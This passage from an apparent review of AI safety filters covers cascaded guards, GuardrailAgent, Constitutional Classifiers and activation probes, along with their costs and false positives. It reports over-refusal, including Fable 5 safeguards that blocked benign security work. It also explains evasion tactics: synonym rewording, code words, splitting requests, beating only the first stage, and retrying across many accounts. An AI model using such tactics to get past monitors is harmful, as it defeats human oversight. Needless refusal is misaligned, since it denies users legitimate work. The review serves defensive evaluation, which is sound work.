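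The researchers also tested styles that the guards hadn't trained on, such as legalese and pirate talk. All six guards now flipped less often on answers they had confidently rated unsafe, but three flipped more often on answers they had confidently rated safe. Users with an unusual style could therefore run into more false positives.

The training needs only one graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. Its weak point is the model that labels sentence pairs as paraphrases. On a standard test, 64% of the pairs it labeled as paraphrases did have the same meaning, or 83% if the researchers kept only its most confident labels. It labeled "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in". A guard trained on such pairs learns to ignore some real differences in meaning.

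Nobody in this study was trying to get past the guards. An evader would have to search longer for a rewording that works, but the study doesn't measure how much longer.

### Passing doubtful items to a better judge

A large model usually classifies text better than a small one, but few companies can afford to run it on everything. A cheap filter can check every item and pass only the doubtful ones to the large model.

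Suppose 1,000,000 items arrive and 1,000 of them are harmful. The lightweight filter escalates 8% of all items, including 900 of the harmful ones. The judge then blocks 95% of the harmful items it sees and mistakenly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Passed by the cheap filter without review | 100 | 919,900 |
| Escalated to the judge | 900 | 79,100 |
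| Blocked by the judge | 855 | 791 |

If the simple filter uses 1 unit of compute per item and the judge uses 100, running the filter on all 1,000,000 items and the judge on only 80,000 of them takes 1,000,000 + 80,000 × 100 = 9 million units, compared with 100 million for judging everything.

The 100 harmful items that the first filter lets through never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge would raise the number blocked only from 855 to 900. An evader therefore doesn't have to get past the judge. If rewording harmful items means the first filter escalates only 300 of them instead of 900, the system blocks only 285, even though the judge still catches 95% of the harmful items it receives.

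The operator can lower the threshold for escalation. Sending 16% of items to the judge would use 17 million units, still much less than judging everything. Because the lightweight filter only escalates items and doesn't block them, its false positives use extra computing time but don't annoy anyone.

#### Checking everything twice

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system with three checks, so that later checks can catch an attack the first one misses. The first check compares a prompt with about 2,400 known attack prompts and blocks it if it is too similar. Every other prompt goes to a language model that compares it with summaries of 30 papers about attack methods. If the prompt passes that too, a third check examines the chatbot's answer.

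The drawback is that every harmless prompt goes through all the checks, which take about ten seconds per prompt and cost about $9 per 1,000 prompts.

When protecting ChatGLM3-6B, an old model with weak safety training, GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. But it also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. One of the flagged prompts asked for a one-day itinerary for Rome. It resembled a travel itinerary request in the collection of known attacks, which evidently included some harmless prompts.

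Chang and colleagues then had a language model reword 1,440 attack prompts. It replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt was no longer too similar to the known attacks.

| | Reworded prompts | Original prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | 232 (16.1%) | – |
| Passed both checks on the prompt | 48 (3.3%) | 6.9% |
| Succeeded | 20 (1.4%) | 4.9% |

The reworded attacks did worse than the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that replacing so many words damaged whatever had made the attacks work. Consistent with this, about 42% of the reworded prompts that got past both checks succeeded (20 of 48), compared with about 71% of the originals (4.9 / 6.9). Spammers had a similar problem in 2007, when automatic synonym replacement turned "go" into "locomote".

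Rewording doesn't necessarily leave an attacker worse off, though. Someone who has both versions can send the original first and the reworded one only if the original fails, which would succeed between 4.9% and 6.3% of the time. The rewording program was also a weak attack because it targeted only the first check. It got no feedback on whether the later checks or the chatbot itself would accept a prompt, so it had no way to keep the changes that preserved the attack.

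GuardrailAgent also adds a prompt to its collection of known attacks when its check on the answer catches an attack that the earlier checks missed. Starting with an empty collection, it went from catching 3.3% of attacks to 80% after about 90 attacks. Like Kizzle's comparison of unpacked code, this shortens the time defenders take to respond. It works best against attacks built from a template, and less well against attacks that a program rewrites each time.

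### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Code words can defeat a filter that reads only the answer. For example, if the prompt uses "food flavourings" to mean a dangerous chemical, the reply looks innocent unless the filter has also read the prompt. An attacker can also split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples generated from written rules about what its Claude models may help with. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and paid testers got past both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it.

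The disguises already made the model much less able to help attackers. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two scores suggests that some disguises weaken the model less than others, and attackers will look for those.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, which adds little computation because the model has already produced the hidden states that the probe reads. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

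| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious breaches found by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The three newer systems had only 8 breaches in about 993,000 attempts, so luck could easily explain the differences between them. At the third system's rate, testers of the fourth would have found about 1.7 breaches, and they found one. The combined rate for the three newer systems is well under half the old rate, but the comparison is imperfect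 because the testers' questions and payments changed along the way.

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the final system would have refused 0.05%. Some of those refused exchanges were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless exchanges refused was probably lower. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

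The second stage combines the probe's score with the classifier's in nearly equal parts. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so a disguise that gets past one may not get past the other. But an attack never reaches the classifier if the probe doesn't escalate it.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, reports that Google DeepMind also uses systems that start with a probe. Reflection AI has built a probe that looks for help with hacking. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text. The probe slowed the service by only 0.6%, but needed an extra graphics processor. Both detectors could flag up to 5% of harmless sessions. The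 sessions were deliberately difficult, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, but a service that refused 5% of its ordinary users' work would soon lose those users.

Probes are still prone to shortcuts, but better training data helps. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes designed to detect hidden instructions. A standard probe flagged 80% of the harmless counterparts to attack conversations and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut these figures to 17% and 11%, which are still far too high for a probe that blocks without a second check.

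### Telling the evader less

All of these filters are easier to get past if an evader can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, an evader has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 95% chance in 300.

Alfano and colleagues measured something similar with an automated attacker that adapts to a model's replies. Against fixed defences, it achieved 50 of 100 harmful goals within 30 queries per goal, and 84 within 256. A limit of 30 queries per goal would therefore have prevented 34 of those 84 successes. An older attack program achieved only 54 goals within 256 queries.

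A rate limit barely affects most users, because few people send hundreds of versions of the same request. But an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts. Banning accounts makes this harder. If a service closes an account after three blocked messages, someone who needs about 100 attempts will use up about 33 accounts, which is a nuisance if each one requires a phone number or a payment card.

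Bans can be very unfair to people whose honest work resembles abuse. Suppose three blocks trigger a ban, and a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of messages at random. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a month then has about a 1.4% chance of being banned that month. But if a security researcher's normal work sets off the filter 5% of the time, the ban will come after about 60 messages.

A service can also hide or delay its verdicts. If it closes accounts once a week, a spammer can't tell which of that week's messages was to blame, but those messages have already gone out. If it blocks messages silently, the sender isn't told that they failed to arrive. Spammers can find out by writing to their own accounts, as they did with Hotmail. The clinic in the SpamAssassin example wouldn't think to do this, so it wouldn't know to reword its reminder or complain. Silent blocking can therefore hurt honest senders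 more than spammers.

Random errors also make a filter harder to learn, and they worked well in Wong and colleagues' training runs. But they are a bad idea when people can retry, because a filter that misses 10% of attacks at random will eventually let an attack through if someone keeps resubmitting it unchanged.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had hidden safeguards that reduced the model's abilities for people developing advanced language models. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that critics called this "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologised two days after the release.

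Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were visible but unpopular. One researcher complained that the model wouldn't even help with reading a blog post. According to 凤凰网's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), Matt Suiche, another security specialist, thought the system relied heavily on keywords, but he also thought it reasonable to start strict and loosen the rules later. Because these users could see the blocks, they could at least report them, and they could also apply to a programme that gives vetted professionals fewer restrictions. Vetting takes time for both sides, but it gives the company evidence about the person that the wording of a request can't provide, and an evader would have to fake or steal an identity to get through.

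Strict safeguards can also make a model less useful for unrelated work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have the same weights but different safeguards. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and lowered its score by 5.1 points.

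### Testing against someone who adapts

Developers often test a filter on a fixed collection of attacks. Even if the filter catches 990 of 1,000, an attacker who finds one of the other ten can use it repeatedly. The score is an average over the collection, and attackers don't choose from it at random.

The attacks in a collection are also usually designed to beat some other defence. Alfano and colleagues took recorded attacks on their company's model, of which 8.27% had succeeded, and calculated that their probe would have cut this to 0.56%. The attackers had adapted to the model but not to the probe. With the probe in place, they would have tried something else, so 0.56% is a best case. GuardrailAgent's results show the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks more directly. On ChatGLM3-6B, it caught every attack from several programs that use fixed templates, but only 76% to 78% of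 those from two programs that revise each prompt after seeing the model's reply.

A better test gives the attacker at least as much knowledge, feedback and time as a real one would have. The attacker should target the whole system, because beating one stage may achieve nothing or may be enough on its own. Testers should also check that an attack that gets through still serves its purpose, since a prompt that passes every filter but produces nonsense isn't much of a threat. They should measure false positives on ordinary traffic at the same settings, because a filter that blocks everything would pass any test that includes only attacks.

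Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and that the only serious breach took 30 hours to find. Reporting the result in hours is more informative than reporting a percentage, because a company can compare hours with the time a real attacker might be willing to spend.

Even a test like this can miss successful attacks. In the paid testing of the two-stage system without a probe, nobody found a single method that got it to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme later used automated tools and much effort to find methods that worked across questions. *AI Safety at the Frontier* also reports a fully automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers whose only feedback was whether each attempt was blocked. Paid testers working by hand are therefore a poor substitute for an automated attacker with a large budget,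 and developers who can afford both should use both.
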